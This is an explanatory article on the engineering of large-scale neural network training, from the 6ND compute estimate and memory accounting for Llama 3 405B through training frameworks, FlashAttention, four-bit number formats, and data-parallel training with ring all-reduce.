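# Large-scale neural network training: the software behind it and what growing compute means for AI progress

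## What a training run computes and why it needs many chips

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that make the function useful. A computer runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Small networks train on a single chip, but large ones need thousands of chips working together. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew wide attention to the method in 2012, trained on two graphics chips. By 2026 the largest runs used more than 100,000 chips. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

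The chips are accelerators, processors built for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of a neural network's work. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), especially NVIDIA's. Google makes its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies seldom publish much about their largest runs, but Meta did for Llama 3 405B, a language model it released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Newer runs are bigger, but the same calculations apply to them.

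### One training step

In pretraining, the first phase of its training, a language model's only task is to predict the next token in a stretch of text. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an online book about training on GPU clusters, divides each training step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimisation step. The training software measures the prediction error after the forward pass and before the backward pass.

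A step starts with a batch of text, which held 16 million tokens for most of the Llama 3 405B run. In the forward pass, software turns the tokens into lists of numbers and sends them through the model's 126 layers. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices of parameters, applies some operations that take less compute, and passes the result on. The model then outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

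The error, or loss, compares those probabilities with the actual text. For each position it takes the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to the token that really came next, and averages the negative logarithms over the $n$ positions in the batch:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

A correct token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a 50% chance, and 4.6 if the model gave it a 1% chance.

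The backward pass then computes the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that measures how a small change in that parameter would change the loss. It applies the chain rule of calculus from the last layer back to the first, using each layer's inputs from the forward pass. The chip must therefore keep these intermediate results, called activations, in memory until the backward pass reaches them, or compute them again.

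Last, the optimiser changes the parameters. The crudest rule subtracts the gradient times a small constant, the learning rate. A more popular rule is *Adam* (2014), and Meta used a close variant of it. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient $g$ and one of the gradient's square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

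Each step moves the parameter by roughly the learning rate times $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, after a correction for both averages starting at zero. So a parameter whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by nearly the full learning rate each step, while one whose gradient keeps changing sign between batches hardly moves.

Each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the steps must run one after another. Meta's learning-rate schedule covered 1.2 million steps. Extra chips therefore help only if they can share the work within a single step.

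### Where the six in 6ND comes from

There is a simple estimate of how much arithmetic all this takes:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications), $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by counting operations in the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models.

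The six is two plus four. Take one layer whose parameters form a matrix $W$ with $P$ rows and $M$ columns, and give it $T$ tokens, each a list of $P$ numbers, stacked into a matrix $X$. The forward pass computes $Y = XW$. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication, and the chip adds the product to a running sum. That makes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or $2TPM$ for the layer. The backward pass needs two matrix products, which How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives from the chain rule:

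$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = X^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial X} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}\,W^{\top}$$

The product on the left is the gradient for the layer's own parameters. The product on the right is the gradient for the layer's input, which the preceding layer uses to compute its own gradients. Each product takes another $2TPM$ FLOP, bringing the total to 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

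The estimate leaves out several things that rarely matter much for a big model. The first layer has no layer before it, so it can skip the gradient for its input. Epoch AI checked this with a profiler (a tool that counts operations as a program runs) and found that the backward pass took about as much computation as the forward pass in the first layer and twice as much in the others, so the ratio for a deep network is close to two to one. The optimiser matters even less. Epoch AI counts about 18 FLOP per parameter for Adam, but only once per batch, while the forward and backward passes over a batch of 16 million tokens take about 96 million FLOP per parameter.

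The main thing $6ND$ leaves out is attention, the operation by which a Transformer relates the tokens of a text to one another. Attention takes more arithmetic per token as the text gets longer. How To Scale Your Model puts the ratio of attention arithmetic to everything else at about $s/8d$, where $s$ is the length of the text in tokens and $d$ is the width of the model, meaning how many numbers represent each token. Llama 3 405B has a width of 16,384 and trained mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the ratio was about 6%. Late in pretraining, Meta increased the length to 131,072 tokens, where the ratio is one and $6ND$ would miss half the arithmetic, but the whole long-context phase used only about 800 billion tokens.

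Studies also differ on what $N$ counts. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers, while DeepMind's later Chinchilla study counted all parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference, which matters for small models. In Llama 3 405B, the embedding table holds only about 2 billion parameters, or half a percent of the total. A larger correction applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. For these models, $N$ must count only the parameters each token uses.

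Llama 3 405B is not a mixture of experts, so every token uses all of it:

$$C \approx 6 \times (4.05\times10^{11}) \times (1.56\times10^{13}) \approx 3.8\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Meta's own figure is the same.

### Three thousand years on one chip

Converting FLOP into time requires the chip's speed, and the figure on the specification sheet can be misleading. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second (FLOP/s) in BF16, the 16-bit number format now used for most training arithmetic, but marks the format with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, part of the documentation for a computing cluster, says that the starred figures assume sparsity and are half as high without it. Sparsity is a feature that speeds up the chip when the matrices contain zeros in a regular pattern. Ordinary training does not use it, so the relevant peak is about 989 trillion FLOP/s.

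No large run reaches the peak. Utilisation, or in full model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), is the share of it that goes into operations the model requires:

$$\text{utilisation} = \frac{\text{model FLOP per token} \times \text{tokens per second}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s per chip}}$$

*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the systems that train and run language models, uses this definition. The numerator leaves out operations used to recompute activations to save memory. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* gives a sensible reason for this. A chip with enough memory to avoid recomputation does fewer operations and may finish sooner, but it could score lower on a measure that counted those extra operations.

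Meta reported 38 to 43% utilisation for Llama 3 405B. At 40%, one H100 does about $4\times10^{14}$ useful FLOP/s and would need $9.6\times10^{10}$ seconds, or about 3,000 years, for the run. At the same utilisation, 16,384 chips would need about 68 days. The real run must have taken somewhat longer, since Meta used only 8,192 chips for part of it and lost some time to hardware failures. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, from the same textbook as the derivation above, does the same calculation for the smaller Llama 3 70B and gets 435 years on one TPU at its peak rate, against 44 days on 8,960 TPUs at 40% utilisation.

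Forty per cent utilisation is a good result, and newer hardware does not guarantee it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on NVIDIA's B300, or 18% when the average includes the slow warm-up after each restart. But the B300's peak is 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, so 21% utilisation is about 470 trillion FLOP/s per chip, somewhat more than the 400 trillion that Meta got from each H100. Utilisation measures how well a run uses its chips, and is a poor guide to speed on its own.

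### A model that does not fit

One H100 could not train Llama 3 405B, even with unlimited time, because the chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and the training state is about eighty times larger. The usual way to count this state comes from *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft paper on saving memory in training. The count assumes the Adam optimiser and mixed precision, in which the forward and backward passes use fast 16-bit numbers while the optimiser works in 32 bits. The optimiser keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights (the parameters that multiply inputs) because a 16-bit number holds only a few significant digits, and many updates are so small that rounding would erase them.

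| What the chips store | Bytes per parameter | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| Weights, 32-bit copy | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 3.24 TB |
| Total | 16 | 6.48 TB |

At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of a 405-billion-parameter model would completely fill the memory of 81 H100s. The 16-bit weights alone would need eleven. The 16-byte figure is a convention, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it, but the actual total depends on the software. Some programs also keep gradients in 32 bits, which raises the total to 20 bytes per parameter, or 8.1 terabytes for a model of this size. Meta added up its gradients in 32 bits for numerical stability.

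Activations also take up memory, and the amount grows with the batch size. For a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192, How To Scale Your Model estimates that keeping every activation for a batch of 4 million tokens would take 84 terabytes. In practice, nobody keeps them all. Software can process the batch in small portions and add up the gradients. It can also discard activations and recompute them later, but neither method reduces the 16 bytes needed per parameter.

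### The cluster

A training run uses a cluster of chips, and the connections within it vary widely in speed. An NVIDIA H100 GPU reads its own memory at 3.35 terabytes per second. The eight GPUs in one of Meta's servers communicate over NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection, at 900 gigabytes per second per chip, or 450 in each direction. A switch inside the server lets every GPU reach any other at that rate simultaneously. Between servers, traffic uses an ordinary data-centre network at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, a ninth of NVLink's rate in each direction.

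Meta put two servers in each rack and joined 192 racks into a pod of 3,072 GPUs, within which all chips could communicate at full network speed. Eight pods made up the cluster of about 24,000 GPUs, of which the run used up to 16,384. The network between pods could carry only a seventh of the data the chips could send. Newer designs extend the fastest connections to more chips. In NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, all 72 GPUs in a rack share NVLink connections, at 1.8 terabytes per second per chip.

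Programs use these links mostly through collective operations, exchanges in which a whole group of chips takes part at once. In an all-reduce, every chip starts with its own list of numbers, such as a gradient, and every chip ends up with the sum of all the lists. A reduce-scatter also adds the lists, but leaves each chip with a different piece of the sum. An all-gather collects pieces from all the chips and gives everyone the complete list. A reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather amounts to an all-reduce, and the costs add up accordingly. With the common ring method, *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* gives the data that each of $K$ chips must send in an all-reduce of $S$ bytes as

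$$2\,\frac{K-1}{K}\,S$$

For a large group this is close to $2S$, however many chips there are.

Llama 3 405B's gradient takes up 810 gigabytes in 16-bit precision. If every chip had to take part in an all-reduce of the full gradient over the 50-gigabyte-per-second network, the exchange would take about 32 seconds. The arithmetic for a 16-million-token step takes about 6 seconds on 16,384 chips at 40% utilisation.

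Training on many chips requires dividing both the work and the memory, and these two goals conflict. The loss is an average over tokens, so chips can process different parts of a batch and then combine their gradients, but in its plain form this requires a complete model on every chip. Dividing the memory means that a chip regularly needs numbers stored on another chip and may have to wait for them. Ideally, twice as many chips would process twice as many tokens per second. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* explains why this is hard to achieve. Chips can avoid waiting by computing while they communicate, but each added chip increases the communication and leaves every chip with less computation to overlap with it.

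## How software turns a model into fast arithmetic on one chip

In 2012, researchers who wanted to train a large neural network on graphics chips (GPUs) had to write much of the software themselves. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe how they did this for AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It had eight layers and 60 million parameters, and it learned from 1.2 million images. Krizhevsky had already written a GPU program, cuda-convnet, for a much smaller set of images. According to Hsu (2025) in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, Krizhevsky extended it to run on two GPUs and trained AlexNet on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

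The GPUs were NVIDIA GTX 580s with 3 gigabytes of memory each, too little for the whole network, so the team put half of each layer's neurons on each GPU. The GPUs exchanged data only at certain layers. For instance, the third layer took input from both halves of the second, but each half of the fourth took input only from the half of the third on its own GPU. Training took five to six days. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a variant of the network failed to include the right label in its top five guesses for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

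Code like this was hard to reuse for a different idea. Someone who invented a new kind of layer had to write a GPU routine for it, derive its gradient on paper and write a second routine to compute that gradient. Frameworks automated most of this work. A researcher now writes only the forward pass, and the framework computes the gradients, finds a fast GPU routine for each operation and manages the chip's memory.

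### Gradients without pencil and paper

Frameworks get their gradients from reverse-mode automatic differentiation. The method relies on the fact that any numerical program, however long, comes down to a sequence of elementary operations with known derivatives. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, work through a small example:

$$y = \ln(x_1) + x_1x_2 - \sin(x_2), \qquad x_1 = 2,\quad x_2 = 5$$

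The software runs the function and records each operation and its result. Then it goes through the record backwards, working out how much $y$ would change per unit change in each recorded value.

| Recorded operation | Value (read down) | Derivative of $y$ (read up) |
|---|---|---|
| $a = \ln x_1$ | 0.693 | 1 |
| $b = x_1 x_2$ | 10 | 1 |
| $c = \sin x_2$ | −0.959 | −1 |
| $d = a + b$ | 10.693 | 1 |
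| $y = d - c$ | 11.652 | 1 |

The inputs come last. $x_1$ affects $y$ through both $a$ and $b$, so its derivative is the sum of two contributions, $1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 1 \times 5 = 5.5$. For $x_2$, the contributions are $1 \times 2$ through $b$ and $-1 \times \cos 5$ through $c$, which add up to about 1.716. As a check on the first result, raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.01 raises $y$ by about 0.055.

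A single backward sweep gives the derivatives for all the inputs, whether there are two or 405 billion. Estimating them by nudging one input at a time and rerunning the function takes at least one run per input. For a test function of 50 variables, Baydin and colleagues found that computing the gradient took 29 times as long as the function itself with nudging, and about twice as long with the reverse mode. In general, the reverse mode takes two to three times as much computation as the function, in line with the three-to-one ratio behind $6ND$. The sweep also needed the recorded values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to differentiate the multiplication, which is why training has to keep or recompute activations.

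### Four ways to get from Python to the chip

The record of operations is a graph, with arrows showing which results feed into which operations. Frameworks differ mostly in when they build this graph and how much of it they have before the arithmetic starts.

In Caffe, which was developed at Berkeley, users described a network in a configuration file that listed layers from a fixed catalogue. Each layer came with its own forward and backward routines, written in C++ and in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPUs (Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues, *Caffe*, 2014). A standard image network required no programming and could process more than 40 million images a day on one GPU. It was also easy to replace the routines with faster ones. When NVIDIA released a library of tuned routines, described in *cuDNN* (2014), using them in Caffe made the forward pass 1.45 times as fast and the backward pass 1.30 times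 as fast. But anyone whose network needed an operation outside the catalogue had to write both passes by hand, as Krizhevsky had.

Theano, developed mainly in Montreal, worked with smaller pieces. In Theano, a line of Python such as `z = x * y` adds a multiplication to a graph, to be carried out later when the numbers are supplied. *Theano* (Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues, 2016) describes how the software first applies the chain rule to the graph, which adds more operations, and then simplifies the result. For example, it replaces $xy/y$ with $x$, and $\log(1+x)$ with a version that stays accurate when $x$ is tiny. It then generates C++ or CUDA code and compiles it. Programs written in Google's TensorFlow originally also built the graph first and ran it afterwards, as *TensorFlow* (2016) shows.

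Having the whole graph in advance is ideal for a compiler, but it makes programming awkward. An ordinary Python loop ran while Theano was building the graph, before there were any data, so it could not depend on the data. Theano had a special operation called Scan for loops that needed the data, but compiling graphs with nested Scans could take hours before the developers improved it. Debugging was also unpleasant, because printing a variable halfway through a model showed a symbol instead of a number.

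PyTorch dropped the separate graph-building stage. It executes each line immediately and records the operations as they happen, much as in the table above. Loops and branches need no special treatment because the record contains only what actually ran. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *PyTorch*, stress that print statements and standard debuggers work as usual. Python is slow, so PyTorch has it do little more than queue operations for the GPU from the computer's ordinary processor. The GPU stays busy as long as each operation takes longer to run than Python needs to queue the next. The developers were willing to give up 10% of speed for a much simpler system, but not 100%. They also gave up the chance to combine operations, a loss that is harder to measure, because PyTorch starts each operation before Python has issued the next.

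JAX, another Google framework, is designed to let users write ordinary-looking Python and still produce a graph to compile. *Compiling machine learning programs via high-level tracing* (2018) introduced it. JAX calls the user's function with stand-ins that have the arrays' shapes and number formats but no values, and records the operations the function applies to them. It passes the recording to XLA, a compiler that TensorFlow also uses. The recording is itself a function, so JAX can transform it into another function, such as one that returns the gradient or one that handles a whole batch.

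Tracing works reliably only for pure functions, which depend only on their inputs and change nothing else. Training code, however, has to change many things, including the parameters. *Handling JAX* (Ebresafe, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the workarounds. Flax NNX, a popular library, splits a changeable model into a fixed structure and a set of arrays, passes the arrays through the compiled function and copies the updates back, which slows down the training loop. JAX's own tool for catching errors cannot stop a loop before every iteration has finished. *LazyTensor* (2021) notes that users must restructure programs containing code that JAX cannot trace, such as a call to an outside simulator. XLA also needs the shape of every array, and according to *Swift for TensorFlow* (2021), a change in the input's dimensions can trigger a new compilation. These limits matter little in pretraining,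 where the same function runs many times on batches of the same shape. Google trains its large language models with JAX, and Anthropic also uses it.

PyTorch's developers wanted a compiler too, but needed several attempts to build one. Ansel lists the failures in his slides for *PyTorch 2*. One tool recorded a run and replayed it, which gave wrong answers if the Python code would have behaved differently the next time. Another translated Python source code into a graph in advance, but worked on only about 45% of real models. *PyTorch 2* (2024) describes the version that lasted, torch.compile. Before Python runs a program, it converts the source into bytecode, a list of simple instructions. A component called TorchDynamo intercepts the bytecode before it runs and collects stretches of PyTorch operations into graphs. When it reaches code it cannot capture, it ends the graph, lets Python run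 that code normally, and then starts a new graph. A second component, TorchInductor, compiles the graphs. Across more than 180 models of many kinds on NVIDIA's A100 GPU, torch.compile made training 1.41 times as fast on average and running trained models 2.27 times as fast. A large Transformer that already uses hand-tuned routines may gain less.

### Why moving data often costs more than arithmetic

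Much of the speedup from these compilers comes from moving less data between a GPU's main memory and its arithmetic units. The H100 has a peak BF16 speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, but its memory can move only 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so a program must do about 295 FLOP for every byte it moves to keep the arithmetic units busy.

Large matrix multiplications manage this easily. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $2n^3$ FLOP. In a 16-bit format each matrix occupies $2n^2$ bytes, and the chip has to read two and write one:

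$$\frac{2n^3}{3 \times 2n^2} = \frac{n}{3}\ \text{FLOP per byte}$$

The break-even point is a matrix about 890 numbers wide. At 16,384, the width of Llama 3 405B, the ratio is about 5,500. (The formula assumes that the chip fetches each number only once, which takes careful programming, because the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units cannot hold whole matrices. Tuned libraries work through them in blocks and come reasonably close.)

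Most other operations run far below the chip's peak speed. Adding two 16-bit arrays takes one FLOP for every six bytes moved to or from memory, so an H100 spends nearly all the time moving data. Memory speed limits the chip to about 0.56 trillion FLOP per second, less than a thousandth of its peak.

Kernel fusion reduces the data moved between a GPU's memory and its arithmetic units. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and a simple framework launches one for each operation. Suppose a layer scales a one-gigabyte array, adds a constant to it and then sets the negative values to zero. Three separate kernels each read the gigabyte and write it back, moving six gigabytes in about 1.8 milliseconds. A fused kernel does the same arithmetic but applies all three operations while the numbers are on the chip, so it moves only two gigabytes and takes 0.6 milliseconds. Theano already fused such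 operations, and both XLA and TorchInductor do so, though they don't always make the best choices. *Operator Fusion in XLA* (2023) examined a small simulation of a pole balancing on a cart and found changes that made it up to 10.56 times as fast as XLA's default output. Such a small simulation spends most of its time on overheads, so language models have much less to gain.

### FlashAttention

Attention benefits from fusion more than any other part of a Transformer, but compilers did not discover how to fuse it. For each token, attention computes a score $s_j$ against every token $j$ that it may look at, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one (an operation called softmax), and uses the weights to average a list of numbers $v_j$ from each of those tokens:

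$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The simple implementation of attention computes all the scores, writes them to memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back for the average. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each attention head (a Transformer layer runs many in parallel) has 67 million scores, which take up 134 megabytes. Each of the three input arrays takes up only 2 megabytes at a common size of 128 numbers per token.

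FlashAttention, which dates from 2022, never writes the score matrix to main memory. As *AVO* (2026) summarises it, the algorithm computes scores in tiles small enough to stay on the chip and builds up the output as it goes. The difficulty is that softmax divides by a sum over all the scores, and the early tiles have to be processed before the later scores exist. Programs also subtract the largest score from all the others first, so that the exponentials do not overflow, and the largest may turn up in the last tile. The algorithm therefore keeps a running maximum $m$, a running sum $\ell$ and an unfinished output $o$, and updates them after each tile $B$:

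$$m' = \max\Big(m,\ \max_{j\in B} s_j\Big)$$

$$\ell' = e^{m-m'}\,\ell + \sum_{j\in B} e^{s_j-m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'}\,o + \sum_{j\in B} e^{s_j-m'}\,v_j$$

When a new maximum $m'$ replaces the old maximum $m$, the program multiplies the running totals $o$ and $\ell$ by $e^{m-m'}$ to correct them. After the last tile, the output is $o/\ell$, which is exact except for rounding. In the backward pass, the program recomputes the scores instead of loading them, so it does more arithmetic than the simple version but still finishes sooner.

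New hardware keeps moving the bottleneck. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips roughly doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but not that of exponentials, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) identifies the softmax and the data traffic around it as the limit on attention on these chips. The fourth version of FlashAttention replaces many of the exponentials with polynomial approximations and skips corrections that would barely change the result. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) went further and subtracted a fixed number instead of the running maximum, with a fallback for cases where this is unsafe. Their kernel was 7.3% faster on average over 24 test cases. In causal attention, which most language models use and in which later tokens can't affect earlier ones, the backward pass ran 8% faster but the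 forward pass ran 1.5% slower. Specialists were still working by hand for gains of this size four years after the first version of FlashAttention.

### Fewer bits per number

The other way to move less data is to store each number in fewer bits. Shorter numbers also need simpler circuits, so a chip can multiply more of them at once. A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its range and mantissa bits that set its precision. Each new format in the table below uses fewer exponent bits, fewer mantissa bits or both.

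| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | $3.4\times10^{38}$ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | $3.4\times10^{38}$ |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 |

FP32 was the default in the early years. Switching to FP16 halves the memory traffic, but the smallest positive number FP16 can represent is about $6\times10^{-8}$. Many gradients are smaller than that, so they round to zero and no longer contribute to parameter updates. Loss scaling fixes this by multiplying the loss by, say, 1,024 before the backward pass. By the chain rule, every gradient is then 1,024 times as large, so a gradient of $10^{-8}$ becomes about $10^{-5}$, which FP16 can represent. The software divides the gradients by 1,024 in FP32 before it updates the parameters. If the factor is too large and some gradients overflow, the software skips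 that step and tries a smaller factor.

BF16 made the trick unnecessary because it has as many exponent bits as FP32, and so practically the same range. It has only two or three significant digits, but neural networks train well despite the coarse rounding, as long as sums and the optimiser's copy of the weights stay in 32 bits. FP8 has little range or precision, so software must store a scale factor for each array, or each block of an array, to bring the values into range. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in FP8 in 2024.

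Apart from its sign, a 4-bit floating-point (FP4) number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format makes this usable by giving each block of 16 numbers an 8-bit scale factor and the whole array a 32-bit one, so each number takes up about 4.5 bits. If the largest value in a block is 0.12, dividing by a scale factor of 0.02 turns it into 6 and a neighbouring 0.044 into 2.2. Rounding 2.2 to the nearest available value always gives 2, and the error builds up if this happens at every step. Stochastic rounding gives 3 with a probability of 20% and 2 otherwise, so the average result is 2.2.

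NVIDIA tested the format in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) by training a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The NVFP4 recipe used stochastic rounding for gradients only. It mixed the values within small groups before computing the weight gradients, so that one extreme value did not distort the scale for its whole block. It also rounded weights in square blocks so that the forward and backward passes used the same rounded numbers. Attention, embeddings and about 16% of the linear layers (those that multiply by a weight matrix) stayed in higher precision, because training diverged when every linear layer used FP4.

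For most of the run, the NVFP4 model's loss was less than 1% above the FP8 model's. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% near the end, as the learning rate fell. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did better on several other tests but worse on coding, where it scored 56.7% against 59.5%. NVIDIA suspects the coding difference is noise. With only one run of each kind, the results suggest only that any harm to the model's quality was small.

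NVIDIA has since used the format for models it released. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model pretrained in NVFP4 from start to finish. A trial switch to an 8-bit format late in the run lowered the loss but brought no lasting improvement on any task. The larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion parameters, of which each token uses 55 billion, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, that is about $6.6\times10^{24}$ FLOP, a sixth of Llama 3 405B's training compute. To measure how much four-bit training raised the loss, NVIDIA copied the model at three points in the run, continued training the copies in BF16 for 74 billion tokens and compared the losses. The average gap was below 0.4%. That probably understates the effect, since the copies had already done all their earlier training in four bits. A true comparison would need a second full run in BF16,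 which would be expensive.

Researchers have not yet settled on a recipe for four-bit training. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared several recipes on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. Even with the best recipe, the smaller model diverged after about 300 billion tokens when all its linear layers were in four bits. With the last 15% of the network in BF16, it reached a trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2% above that of a BF16 run. The ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often led at first, so researchers who rely on short experiments can choose the wrong one.

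The gain in speed can also be disappointing. On NVIDIA's GB200, four-bit matrix multiplication has four times the peak rate of BF16. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4, reports a speed-up of roughly 20% for the whole training process. If the four-bit multiplications ran four times as fast and nothing else changed, a gain of that size would mean they had taken only 22% of the original time. Their actual share was probably larger, and converting numbers into the new format took up some of the time saved. The rest of each step, including attention and the optimiser, ran no faster.

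## Training copies of a model on many chips at once

Even if it did arithmetic four times as fast, a single H100 would need more than 700 years to train Llama 3 405B. Large training runs therefore split each batch among many chips. The simplest method is data parallelism, in which each chip holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its share of the examples.

*Horovod* (Sergeev and Del Balso, 2018) describes the procedure. Each replica runs the forward and backward passes on a different part of the batch to compute its own gradient. The chips then average these gradients, and every replica uses the average to update its parameters before the next step. Because the replicas start identical and apply the same updates, they stay identical without exchanging parameters.

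Because the loss is an average over examples, the result is the same, apart from rounding, as if one chip had processed the whole batch. Suppose four examples have gradients of 1, 3, 4 and 8 for some parameter. The average is 4. If one chip averages the first two gradients and another averages the last two, they get 2 and 6, which also average 4.

### Why the chips wait for one another

Google's DistBelief, an early framework for large networks, used parameter servers, machines that store the parameters and collect gradients from the workers that compute them. The workers ran asynchronously, each fetching the current parameters, computing a gradient, sending it to the servers and starting again without waiting for the others. This keeps every machine busy, and a slow or broken worker doesn't delay the rest.

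The drawback is that gradients arrive late. With 100 workers of equal speed, the servers apply about 99 other updates between the moment a worker fetches the parameters and the moment its gradient comes back. By then, the parameters used to compute the gradient are out of date. A lower learning rate limits the damage but slows training. Gradients also arrive in a different order from run to run, which makes bugs hard to reproduce.

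Synchronous training, in which all the chips finish a step before any of them starts the next, avoids these problems. But every step takes as long as the slowest chip needs, and one failure can stop the whole run. Most large-scale systems use synchronous training despite these drawbacks, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). The chips in a cluster are usually identical and do equal amounts of work, so they rarely wait long for each other. Synchronous training also needs a fast way to average gradients and a batch large enough to keep all the chips busy.

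Parameter servers can average gradients synchronously too, but they easily become a bottleneck. ResNet-101, an image network that Uber used in its tests, has about 45 million parameters, so its gradient is 180 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. If 128 workers send their gradients to one server, it receives 23 gigabytes per step, which takes more than 7 seconds on a 25-gigabit network like Uber's. Adding servers spreads the load, but then every worker exchanges data with every server, which can overload the network. When Uber trained on 128 GPUs with TensorFlow's standard package, communication wasted about half of the computing capacity.

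### Passing gradients around a ring

Ring all-reduce needs no server. The chips form a ring, and each receives data from one neighbour and sends data to the other. With four chips, each cuts its gradient into four chunks, A to D. Chip 1 sends its chunk A to chip 2, which adds its own A and sends the sum to chip 3. Chip 3 does the same and sends the result to chip 4, which adds its own A to complete the sum. At the same time, the other chunks travel round the ring, B from chip 2 to chip 1, C from chip 3 to chip 2, and D from chip 4 to chip 3, so every link is always in use.

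After three transfers, each chip has the complete sum of one chunk, which finishes the reduce-scatter. In the all-gather that follows, the finished chunks travel round the ring for another three transfers, and each chip keeps a copy of each chunk it receives and passes it on.

With $K$ chips and a gradient of $S$ bytes, each chunk has $S/K$ bytes. Each chip sends one chunk in each of $K-1$ transfers, and does so twice:

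$$2 \times (K-1) \times \frac{S}{K} = 2\,\frac{K-1}{K}\,S$$

This comes to $1.5S$ for four chips and $1.98S$ for 128. In the ResNet-101 example, each chip sends about 0.36 gigabytes, which takes 0.11 seconds.

Sergeev and Del Balso trace the algorithm to a 2009 paper by Patarasuk and Yuan, who argued that it uses the network as efficiently as possible when there is enough data to send. Baidu promoted it for deep learning in 2017. However, the $2(K-1)$ transfers have to happen one after another, and each has a short start-up delay. With a 10-microsecond delay, a ring of 16,384 chips would lose about a third of a second per step, so rings work best when they are fairly short.

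### Horovod and hidden communication

Uber built a library called Horovod that uses ring all-reduce. It worked only with TensorFlow at first and later also with PyTorch. A user adds a few lines to a program written for one GPU. Those lines start the library, assign a GPU to each copy of the program, send the initial parameters from one copy to the others, and wrap the optimiser so that it averages gradients before every update. NVIDIA's NCCL library handles the communication between GPUs.

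Networks with many layers produce many small gradients, and sending each one separately wastes time on start-up delays. Horovod collects them in a 64-megabyte buffer and sends them together, which sped up training by up to 65% for some networks. On 128 GPUs, it reached 88% of ideal speed with the image networks ResNet-101 and Inception V3. VGG-16 depended more on communication between machines because it has far more parameters relative to the arithmetic it does. Hardware that moves data directly between the machines' memories sped up VGG-16 by 30%, but the other two by only 3 to 4%.

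Communication adds little time to training if it happens during the backward pass, which produces the last layer's gradient first. *Performance Analysis and Comparison of Distributed Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes how Horovod sends the gradients of later layers while the chips are still computing those of earlier layers.

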